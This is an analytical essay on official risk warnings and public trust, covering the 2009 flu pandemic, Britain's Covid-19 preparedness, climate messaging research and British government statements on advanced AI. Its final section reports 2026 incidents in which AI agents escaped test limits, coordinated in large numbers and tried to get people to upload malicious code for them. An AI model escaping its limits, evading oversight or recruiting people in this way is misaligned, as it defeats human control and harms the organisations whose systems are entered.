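The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called it a false pandemic and accused drug companies of influencing the decision. Critics pointed out that the WHO had earlier that year removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website.

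Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, made a more careful case, which Inside Story summarised. They thought the WHO had dropped its requirement that a pandemic virus be completely new and cause severe disease, just before a virus appeared that met only the new definition. They blamed rigid planning, not a conspiracy.

Keiji Fukuda, the WHO's senior flu official, replied that the pandemic was real and that calling it fake was irresponsible. In 2011 an independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 affair, reviewed the WHO's conduct. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but faulted the organisation for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for describing pandemics inconsistently. Outsiders therefore could not check who had given the advice or what "pandemic" meant, which gave them avoidable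 grounds for suspicion.

Much of the argument over the 2009 H1N1 flu was about the word "pandemic". Epidemiologists use it to describe how widely a disease spreads, but Hine found that many people took it to mean a very severe disease. The flu still killed many people. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide, but Fatimah Dawood and colleagues later estimated the true number in the first year at about 284,000. Governments could have avoided some of the confusion by reporting spread and severity separately. Someone who hears "worldwide but usually mild" has less reason to feel misled when most patients recover.

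### 2020: ready for the wrong pandemic

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British risk assessments consistently described pandemic flu as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3% in any year, which implies about 14% over five years, and that 750,000 people might die in the worst case. Acknowledging this danger was not enough to make Britain ready for Covid-19. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

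In the risk assessments, the worst case for flu was between 750,000 and 820,000 deaths. For any other new infectious disease, it was about 200 deaths in the 2014 and 2019 assessments and no more than 1,000 in the 2016 one. Planners had based the non-flu scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in 2002 and 2003 but did not spread easily enough to become a pandemic. A coronavirus that spread as easily as flu fitted neither scenario. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, rejected some witnesses' claim that nobody could have foreseen one, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that a larger outbreak was possible.

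Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil emergency planning, testified that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. She had expected to adapt the flu plans as events unfolded. That would have been reasonable if the plans had covered what other pandemics would require, but they did not. Planners had treated mass illness as inevitable and concentrated on coping with it. They gave too little thought to stopping the spread through large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation, or to the side effects of restrictions. In 2013, Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had urged the prime minister to use the risk assessment more for prevention.

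The assessments also contained reassurance that may have been false. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett's team asked for it and received only interim plans from public health agencies. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. As with the asteroid, officials were franker about the danger than about their ability to deal with it. Readers cannot easily check claims about that ability, although those claims may determine whether anyone presses for better preparation.

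This failure differs from the 1976 and 2009 episodes. Ministers had warned of a pandemic for years, yet preparation was lacking. The warning focused too narrowly on one virus, and the government did not connect it to a list of things to build or buy. In his Y2K reports, by contrast, Koskinen told the public how much work remained.

### Early reassurance and the advice on masks

Some leaders played down Covid-19 after it had arrived. On 19 March 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked to play the virus down because "I don't want to create a panic". The public learned of the interview in September. His remark is an unusually plain statement of the belief, which disaster sociologists reject, that warning the public causes panic.

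Brazil offers better evidence of the effect on behaviour. President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the danger in public and argued against isolation. Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata used mobile phone data to compare movement in places that had voted for him with movement elsewhere. After his statements, people stayed at home less in the places that had supported him. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the timing suggests that his reassurance changed what people did. It seems to have had the most effect on people who trusted him, so false reassurance is more dangerous when it comes from a trusted official.

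Officials in several countries also reversed their advice on masks. In February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, told the public to stop buying masks because they were "not effective" in protecting ordinary people, but added that health workers needed them. These claims were hard to reconcile. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone, largely because people without symptoms were spreading the virus. The change was partly a response to new evidence, but the earlier advice was also meant to protect scarce supplies. Officials could have said that masks might help and asked people to leave them for nurses.

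Many people still followed the new advice after the reversal. Gallup found that the share of Americans who had recently worn a mask rose from 38% to 62% by the middle of April. It is harder to establish whether the reversal reduced trust, because the pandemic, the election campaign and arguments over lockdowns affected trust at the same time. In survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down the uncertainty in scientific projections increased support at first, but learning that the projections had been reversed reduced the gain and sometimes lowered trust in science. An official who sounds certain may therefore gain trust at first and lose it months later, and an early survey would miss the loss.

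### How trust moved, and whether it saved lives

Strict measures did not reduce trust at first. Damien Bol and colleagues happened to be running surveys in 15 western European countries in March and April 2020, and people who answered after their country locked down trusted their government slightly more than those who answered before. Dominik Schraff, who studied the Netherlands, attributed a similar rise to fear as cases increased, not to the lockdown. Either explanation suggests that grave news from a government doesn't automatically make people trust it less. People in danger may rally behind their government whether or not it deserves their trust.

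Trust could also fall quickly for reasons unrelated to warnings. On 22 May 2020 British newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were already surveying tens of thousands of people, found that confidence in the government fell sharply in England over the following days, but not in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own governments. General weariness with the pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. People seem to have objected to unfairness, which is a matter of integrity more than competence.

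The best-known evidence that trust affects the outcome of a pandemic comes from Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, who compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022. After adjusting for differences between countries, they found that higher trust predicted fewer infections between January 2020 and September 2021, while standard scores of pandemic preparedness did not. They also calculated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, assuming that trust caused the difference.

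| Kind of trust, if raised to at least Denmark's level | Estimated fall in infections worldwide | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 12.9% | 5.7–17.8% |
| Trust in other people | 40.3% | 24.3–51.4% |

That assumption may be wrong. Countries where people trust each other also tend to have less corruption and better public services, and statistical adjustment may not remove all such differences. Governments may have earned trust by governing well, in which case raising it through better publicity would not prevent infections. The larger estimate concerns trust between citizens, which an official statement can do little to change. The study supports taking trust seriously, but it did not examine whether governments that warned earlier or more candidly were trusted more.

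### Bird flu in 2025 and 2026

Officials have since had to describe another danger that may never develop, this time from H5N1. The virus spread through American dairy herds from 2024 and infected about 70 people in the United States over the next year, most of them farm workers. One patient died in Louisiana in January 2025. The CDC told the public that the current risk was low but that its assessment could change if the virus began to spread between people. It also recommended protective equipment for farm workers. It ended its emergency response in July 2025, after cases had declined.

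This approach avoids two of the problems of 1976 by giving different advice to people at different levels of risk and naming an event that would change the assessment. But "low" describes the current risk of catching the virus, not the chance that it will mutate and start a pandemic. Listeners who take it as a forecast will feel misled if a pandemic starts. Officials could prevent this by adding a sentence about what nobody knows and another about how much vaccine the country has. Discussing vaccine supply would have been awkward in May 2025, when the US health department cancelled a large contract with Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine.

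The UK government responded to Hallett's report by pointing to a more transparent risk register and a new cabinet committee on resilience. Since 2022, its classified assessment has also included more general pandemic scenarios. In autumn 2025, ministers and officials rehearsed their response to a pandemic in Exercise Pegasus, which simulated an outbreak of an enterovirus rather than flu. The 2026 register guide gives the public officials' estimate of how likely a severe pandemic is. People would also need to see the exercise's findings, including the failures, to know whether Britain is better prepared than in 2020.

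### Which mistake costs more?

Preparing too little led to far greater losses of lives and money than preparing too much. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign cost about $137 million and killed perhaps 20 people. Britain's response in 2009 cost £1.2 billion, more than half of which went on preparations made in advance, according to Williams (2010). The Covid-19 inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, cited modelling suggesting that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the delay led to far more deaths than the 1976 campaign did.

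But these totals depend mainly on the viruses. Whether a government's response looks excessive or negligent depends on how deadly the virus turns out to be. If the 2009 virus had been as deadly as feared, critics would now be faulting Donaldson for mentioning only 65,000 deaths. To compare the policies, researchers would need governments that faced the same virus with the same information but warned their people differently. Sweden, Britain and South Korea all faced Covid-19, but they also differed in wealth, health services and experience of earlier outbreaks.

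The comparison is even less certain for trust. Nobody measured how the events of 1976 affected public trust, France's experience in 2009 may have had more to do with its vaccine campaign than with the warning, and the clearest fall in British trust in 2020 followed a breach of the rules. None of these episodes involves a government that correctly reassured people about a virus. Such cases must be common, because most new viruses never cause a pandemic, so looking only at famous failures makes reassurance seem riskier than it usually is.

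Over-warning could also cause a later failure to warn. Officials who remembered the mockery of the 2009 swine flu warnings may have hesitated in early 2020, though no one has shown that they did. If so, part of the harm from the delay should be attributed to over-warning.

The 1976 and 2009 episodes suggest a way to reduce the harm of over-warning. Building a stockpile or testing laboratory requires nothing of the public, so officials can do it while the odds of a pandemic are low. Mass vaccination and lockdowns impose risks and losses on everybody, so officials should say beforehand what evidence would justify them. Under Alexander's proposal to wait for signs of spread before vaccinating, the CDC could have warned the country in March 1976 and still avoided most of the harm when no second outbreak came. With a faster-spreading virus, the same delay might have killed people, so officials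 need to set an early trigger for vaccination and have the vaccine ready before it is met.

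## Climate change: do repeated warnings wear out?

Climate warnings have gone on for more than a generation, whereas people usually learn within a year or two whether a pandemic warning was right. In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose summaries governments approve line by line, has published six full assessments. If repetition alone makes people stop listening, the effect should be visible here.

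The public hears warnings about very different dangers under the name "climate change". Scientists have measured the rise in temperatures and sea levels, and can project both with error ranges. Other possible outcomes are speculative. For example, the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat towards northern Europe, might collapse if it passed a tipping point, beyond which the change would sustain itself and be hard to reverse. Scientists still disagree about how likely this is, and *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026) proposes ways to test whether current models misrepresent the steps that would lead to it.

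Unlike warnings about viruses and asteroids, climate warnings have also met organised opposition from industry. Fossil fuel companies and sympathetic think tanks spent decades telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. If concern falls, people may be tired of the subject, or they may have believed these claims.

### Gloom in 63 countries

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports two studies of how people reacted to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening images caught people's attention but generally did not make them feel personally involved. These findings call into question many campaigners' assumption that frightening people will make them act. The studies are good evidence of how people reacted to an image, but not of what they did afterwards.

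Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They measured several reactions to 11 messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each participant to one message or exercise, or to a control group that read a passage from a literary text. One message, in a style the researchers call "doom and gloom", described the consequences of climate change to arouse negative emotions.

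| What the researchers measured | How they measured it | Average effect of the gloomy message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Four statements, rated from 0 to 100 | No clear change |
| Support for climate policies | Nine policies, rated from 0 to 100 | No clear change |
| Willingness to share information | Yes or no to posting a fact about diet and emissions | Up 12.1% |
| Effort | Up to eight pages of a dull number-checking task, each of which paid for a real tree | Fewer pages completed |

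The gloomy message increased sharing more than any of the other ten messages did, and it increased sharing even among people who mostly doubted climate change. But it seems to have reduced their support for climate policies. This reduction is less certain than the average effects, because the researchers did not ask about beliefs beforehand and had to estimate them with a statistical model.

The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of patience. Another possibility is that gloom made people feel helpless, so that planting a few trees seemed pointless. That would fit the idea that fear without an effective remedy makes people defensive. Some of the negative effects remained after adjusting for time, but the researchers could not settle the question.

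Participants who read the frightening text were more willing to post a tip about eating less meat and dairy, which takes a few seconds and offers something to do. They did not share the text itself. The increase was relative to people who read an unrelated literary passage, so good news could still prompt more sharing than gloom. *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (Center for Media at Risk, 2026), a study of real headlines, found that people were more willing to read and share climate stories that emphasised opportunities than stories that emphasised crisis.

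The type of fear may matter too. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* found that British participants who felt fear supported climate policies more, while those who felt dread did not. The researchers did not induce these feelings, so they could not tell whether fear caused the support.

None of this research shows how people react to a warning from their own government, and Vlasceanu and colleagues did not compare the messages' effects on trust. It does show that a single measure can mislead, since the gloomy message would look successful to someone who counted only shares but harmful to someone who counted only trees.

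### How much uncertainty to admit

*Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), by Lauren Howe and colleagues, tested how a message affects trust. The researchers showed a representative sample of 1,174 Americans a prediction of how far global warming would raise the sea in the next hundred years. One group read only the most likely figure, about 4 feet. A second group also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third read the most likely figure, the worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

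The full range increased the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the single figure, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). The worst case alone made no clear difference. People who read the full range, including the mild outcome, also thought sea-level rise was a more serious problem, according to Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* This supports Deirdre Hine's advice after the 2009 flu pandemic that governments should not publish a worst case on its own.

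Half the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. This cancelled the gain, and the share of people with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among those who had read only the single figure. The pattern was the same whatever people's education or party.

The statement about storms admitted that nobody could put limits on the damage and also said that the damage might be worse. Either could have reduced trust. The study was also fairly small for the number of versions it tested. If the researchers divided people evenly into six groups, each had about 196 members, and two groups of that size can easily differ by 5 points by chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that the admission removed the benefit of the range than that it did additional harm.

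Howe suggests that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that has limits and avoid overwhelming people with uncertainty that does not. This advice is reasonable for sea level but awkward for a speculative risk, because uncertainty without clear limits is often most of what there is to say. An official who left it out might be more trusted at first but accused of concealment later, as British ministers were over BSE.

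### Tipping points

Experiments have given little support to either the hopes or the fears about how people would react to talk of climate tipping points. When climate scientists began to use the term in the mid-2000s, many hoped it would stop people from thinking that warming would be slow and manageable, while others feared it would make them give up.

*Missing the (tipping) point* (Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 851 Norwegians in autumn 2022. Half read a text about tipping points that described abrupt and irreversible change, and half read a text of similar length about climate change in general. Concern rose slightly more in the tipping-point group, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference was barely statistically significant. The largest change was among people who were already worried and became a little more so.

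One reason may be that few participants knew what a tipping point was. Before reading anything, only 13% could give a correct example or describe a feature of one. Of the 153 people who tried, more mentioned irreversibility than any other feature. Few mentioned the speed of the change, which scientists had expected to alarm people.

Bellamy (2023) describes two earlier studies. In one, with 287 people at the University of East Anglia, talk of tipping points was associated with a fatalistic story of helplessness and collapse. In the other, an online experiment with 381 people, some participants read that warming would bring sudden changes and others read that it would be steady. Those told of sudden changes did not think the consequences would be more catastrophic or harder to control. The experiment is better evidence of the message's effect, because the association in the first study may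 arise from fatalists being drawn to talk of collapse.

The newest work comes from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *An Up-HILL Battle*, write that there is no evidence that talk of tipping points makes people see climate change as riskier. This is slightly too strong, because Nadeau's study, which they cite, found a very small increase. To study how people understand the vocabulary, they held focus groups with 29 Met Office staff from a range of professions. Participants relied on everyday meanings, which often differed from the scientific ones. Their emotions depended less on the words than on how soon and how likely they assumed the event was.

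One volume of the IPCC's latest assessment uses the word "collapse" 79 times without defining it. Government officials told the Met Office team that phrases such as "high-impact, low-likelihood" confused them. The team decided to use "high-impact climate possibilities" instead, partly because nobody can calculate a reliable probability for many of these events, which is also the reason to call a risk speculative rather than improbable. But a listener can't tell from "possibility" whether the chance is 1% or 40%. The focus groups can't show whether the public would understand the new phrase better, because all the participants worked for a weather service.

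Uncertainty about where a threshold lies may affect cooperation more than it affects fear. In laboratory games, players contribute money to a common pot and all lose heavily if the total falls short of a target. Groups often reach the target when they know what it is, but tend to fail when it is uncertain, because each player hopes the others will contribute enough. Hurlstone, White and Newell have begun to study what happens when players receive signs that the threshold is moving (*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*).

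### Declaring an emergency

Governments have also tried stronger language by declaring climate emergencies. Over 2,000 local governments and 20 national parliaments had done so by the time the University of Sheffield published *Climate emergencies*, a summary of a review by Linda Westman and colleagues. Westman's team concluded that a declaration can focus attention and build support for action, but may also leave people desensitised, fearful or guilty. The team relied on earlier studies and did not measure how declarations changed public opinion.

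Experiments suggest that the word "emergency" has little effect by itself. In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed people short news posts on Twitter that used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". More than 2,300 people took part, according to Grist. The choice of term did not affect fear, hope, support for policies or intentions to act, but "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible, as Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reported. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with 10,527 participants, found that telling people scientists agree climate change is a crisis worked no better than telling them scientists agree humans are causing it.

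The effects of a parliamentary vote are harder to isolate than those of a word in a headline. The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019 in a motion that did not bind the government. Corner (2019) pointed out in *Climate emergency* that public concern was already at a record high after school strikes, Extinction Rebellion protests and a BBC documentary by David Attenborough. The vote may have increased concern further, but it was probably more a result of that concern than a cause of it.

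Local declarations offer a better test, because some places made them and others did not. Maennig and Rohde's *Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?* compared changes in electric cars' market share in German districts between 2015 and 2023. It found no significant difference between districts that had declared an emergency and the rest. This is evidence that declarations did not affect one expensive purchase, but people may still have become more worried or voted differently.

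No study covered here measured what happens to trust when a council declares an emergency and then does little about it. Slovic's asymmetry principle suggests that a broken promise would do lasting damage, but many residents may never have heard of the promise. A University of Exeter study of 237 British declarations found that 159 set a deadline for decarbonisation, most often 2030. Pollsters could test this by questioning residents now and again in 2031, and comparing councils that met their deadlines with councils that missed them.

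Researchers could also study councils that have rescinded their climate emergency declarations. *UK*, an account by the campaign group Climate Emergency Declaration, describes a backlash in 2025 as right-wing populist parties gained influence on councils. Durham County Council, newly controlled by Reform UK, voted that July to rescind its declaration. If residents' concern about climate change shifts mainly among one party's supporters after such votes, politicians probably influenced them more than the declaration did.

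### Tired or divided?

If people tire of warnings, concern should fall over time in every group that keeps hearing them, and recover when the warnings pause. If people instead follow their politicians, concern should diverge between supporters of different parties, and each party's supporters should change direction when their leaders do.

Gallup has asked Americans for decades how much they worry about global warming. The share who worried "a great deal" was 35% in 1989, 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007, 25% in 2011 and 45% in 2017. The warnings continued after 2011, yet by 2017 concern had risen to its highest level since the question began. Commentators had diagnosed fatigue during the fall from 2007 to 2011, but the later rise suggests that any fatigue was temporary.

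The figures for each party make fatigue an even less likely explanation. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found that between 2001 and 2010 the share of Republicans who thought global warming had already begun to have effects fell from about 49% to 29%. Among Democrats it rose from about 60% to 70%. Democrats lived through the same decade of warnings, so an explanation based on fatigue would have to account for why belief fell only among Republicans.

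Politicians had meanwhile changed their message. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican leader in Congress, appeared in a television advertisement with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi to call for action on climate change. Within a few years he was calling the appearance one of his most foolish decisions, and most leading Republicans opposed new climate laws.

Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins tested several explanations by combining 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into one index of concern. Statements and votes by politicians in Congress, along with the state of the economy, predicted concern best. Extreme weather had no detectable effect. Concern rose with media coverage, which is the opposite of what fatigue would produce. The recession that began in late 2007 is a serious alternative to party politics as an explanation for the fall in concern, because people worried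 about their jobs may think less about the climate. However, it cannot easily explain why the parties had begun to diverge several years earlier.

Politicians may also follow their voters, so a correlation between their views does not show who is leading, but experiments can help. Phillip Ehret, Leaf Van Boven and David Sherman found that Democrats and Republicans both supported a climate policy more when they believed that their own party had proposed it. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news coverage and ran a survey experiment, and concluded that Republicans became more sceptical partly in reaction to hearing Democrats speak about climate change. On this evidence, a minister who repeats a warning can persuade their own party's supporters while making opposing voters more resistant.

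The content of climate messages seems much less divisive than the people who deliver them. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with little difference between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes. The 27-country study also found that messages about scientific agreement did not polarise people and worked better on right-leaning audiences and on those who trusted climate scientists less.

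Messages from opponents of climate science also affect public concern. In *Sampling and processing of climate change information and disinformation across three diverse* countries (the United States, Germany and China), people became more concerned after reading a statement supporting climate science and less concerned after reading one against it. They chose which statements to open, so the results partly reflect their existing opinions. Still, the study suggests how a long campaign of doubt could reduce concern even if nobody tired of warnings.

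Other crises do not necessarily reduce concern about climate change either. *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures* describes an experiment in which reminders of the economic effects of Russia's war on Ukraine, or of Covid-19 restrictions, did not make Germans less willing to support climate measures. However, reading a paragraph in a survey is a weak test of how people respond to a year of high heating bills.

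Together these results make party division a much better explanation than fatigue for the changes in American opinion. Some people may still tire of the warnings and skip articles about climate change while believing what they say, and a poll on concern would miss this. The results also may not hold outside the United States, where the parties disagree unusually strongly about climate change. Britain may soon provide a useful comparison. Its main parties supported the Climate Change Act of 2008 almost unanimously, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. If party cues matter as much as the American research suggests, Conservative voters' concern should fall faster than other people's over the next few years, even though everyone hears the same official warnings.

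### Failed predictions and trust in climate scientists

Critics often say that climate scientists have lost the public's trust by predicting disasters that did not happen. Some predictions did fail. In 2007 the IPCC said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and in January 2010 it admitted that the figure had no sound basis. Al Gore, the former American vice-president, suggested in 2009 that the Arctic Ocean might be almost free of ice in summer within five to seven years, which did not happen.

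The central forecasts did much better. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the temperatures later observed, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Most of the best-known failed forecasts gave a date for an extreme event. If the date passes without the event, people who do not distinguish the measured trend from the speculative extreme may reject both.

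Warnings can also seem to fail because they were misquoted. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require deep cuts in emissions by 2030, and campaigners shortened this to "12 years to save the planet". Robert Kopp, a climate scientist, worries that people will similarly mistake the 1.5°C goal, which governments chose, for a physical tipping point. He warned in Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire* that if people think scientists predicted a catastrophe at 1.5°C and then see nothing special happen, science could lose credibility. The year 2024 was the first with average warming above 1.5°C.

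Surveys of trust give the critics limited support. In January 2025 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, whose trust in scientists averaged 3.62 out of 5. Using the same project, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues found that people in most of the countries trusted climate scientists somewhat less than scientists in general, and that right-leaning people often trusted them least. A single survey cannot show whether failed predictions caused this gap, since political opposition could also produce it.

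The clearest case of a particular event damaging trust is Climategate. In November 2009, hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, and critics accused the scientists of manipulating data, although later inquiries found no fraud. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2008 and again in 2010 and found that trust in scientists had declined, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. Because the scientists were accused of dishonesty rather than of making a wrong forecast, the case is better evidence about trust in scientists' integrity than about trust in their competence.

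More recent falls in trust fit poorly with the timing of climate predictions. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85% in April 2020 to 66% in October 2024, while the share of Democrats fell only from 91% to 88%. No famous climate forecast failed in those years, but the parties argued bitterly about Covid-19. Pew asked about scientists in general, so trust in climate scientists may have changed differently.

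Scientists may also lose trust by telling people what to do. *Preregistration*, the published plan for an experiment on 20 messages meant to strengthen trust in climate scientists, cites work by Risa Palm and colleagues in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that people or governments needed to change their behaviour or policies. The plan also notes that there is little evidence on what builds such trust. Researchers could usefully add an experiment on failed predictions, telling one group about the Himalayan error, a second about the 17 temperature projections and a third about both, then asking everyone separately about the scientists' competence and honesty.

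## What governments have said about advanced AI and how people responded

Few governments spoke publicly about losing control of AI before 2023, although they have warned about climate change since the late 1980s. British ministers at first told people not to lose sleep over the danger, but have since spoken of a "dangerous tipping point". The American president has dismissed the danger. Polls in both countries have found widespread worry, but they do not show how much of it came from official statements, or whether those statements changed how much people trust their government.

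### 2023: not worth losing sleep over

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, said in a speech at the Royal Society that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. His government published its own analysis of the risks, and he announced a new institute to test advanced AI models.

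Sunak said roughly how likely he thought the danger was, how worried people should be, and that experts disagreed about it. Calling it "most unlikely" was risky, though, because experts did not agree that it was, and the volcano experiments suggest that if the event happens, a forecaster loses more credibility for having used such words than for having given a number.

A week later, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit Sunak hosted. The signatories, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They accepted no binding duties, and because so many governments had to agree on the text, it is a poor guide to what any one of them believes.

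### Britain in 2026

In May 2026 an MP cited scientists' warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats (Westminster Brief). Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied by pointing to existing rules on the use of AI, the AI Security Institute, which is the government body that tests advanced models, and new powers over chatbots (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

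Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. That month several AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test at OpenAI. On 4 September, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a committee chair asked Narayan for an update. Three days later Narayan made his written statement to Parliament about the summer's incidents.

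In it, Narayan disclosed details that were embarrassing for both the government and the companies. In one case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days. Some agents had tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. One incident had happened at the AI Security Institute, which stopped the work, investigated and published the results. This admission might have made people think the government more honest but less competent, though no poll appears to have tested this.

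Narayan also offered reassurance. All the incidents had arisen in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and he wrote that existing security practice and monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". But he added that the organisations affected had all met their countries' cyber security standards. These claims can both be true if the first is about the developers who ran the agents and the second about the organisations whose systems the agents entered, but he did not explain this. A reader could reasonably conclude that meeting official standards was not enough protection.

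Narayan warned of a risk to public safety if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it, but he did not say whether he expected this. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

On 12 October ministers named the danger more directly in the Cabinet Office announcement. They described loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight, and warned that an incident with AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Their one concrete result was that two pilot projects had used AI to help find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government computers. Their promises were more tentative. Officials would "explore" stronger legal protections and look at how organisations might report near misses. Woollacott (2026), in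 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough.

Narayan (2026) spoke more freely in a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He described the country as crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", without saying that this was a judgement others might dispute. But he also told people that he understood and shared their anxiety about their jobs and their children's future, and that he would not promise to stop change. Sandman and Lanard would probably prefer this to the soothing or scolding they criticise in nervous officials.

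### The letter of 29 November

Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists mostly of MPs who chair other Commons committees. Liam Byrne, a member, asked how the government was dealing with AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

The prime minister replied by reading from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors, named on its website as de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. They said they "believe,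 though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it if development continued on its current course.

The directors thought that AI really could outrun the means of control, a stronger claim than Narayan's in September, which described what might follow if it did. Unlike officials during the asteroid alert and before Covid-19, they were also candid about the limits of the remedy. They wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

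Burnham attached a long list of actions to the warning. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI under his own chairmanship and the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four principles:

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
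- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI must serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The table compares the main British statements.

| Statement | What might happen | How the speaker marked uncertainty | Action attached |
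|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, October 2023 | Humanity loses control of AI | Called it "most unlikely" and said experts disagreed | A new testing institute |
| Narayan's written statement, 7 September 2026 | A significant risk to public safety and national security | Made it conditional on AI outrunning the means of control | £115 million for two programmes, plus work on cyber security |
| Cabinet Office, 12 October 2026 | AI systems evade human oversight | Gave no estimate of how likely this was | A study of new legal protections and incident reporting |
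| Burnham, quoting the institute, 30 November 2026 | AI outpaces oversight, with possible serious harm | Quoted the words "highly uncertain" | A cabinet committee, a proposed international compact and more money for testing and cyber defence |

None of these statements gave a probability or a date, probably because nobody had a sound basis for one. The table also lists no action that a household could take. Burnham's plans may reassure people that somebody is working on the problem, but frightened listeners can only wait for governments and companies to act.

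The plans also depend on companies being open with the government. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. If officials cannot examine the most capable models, people have less reason to trust even their honest assessments.

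### How the caveats got lost

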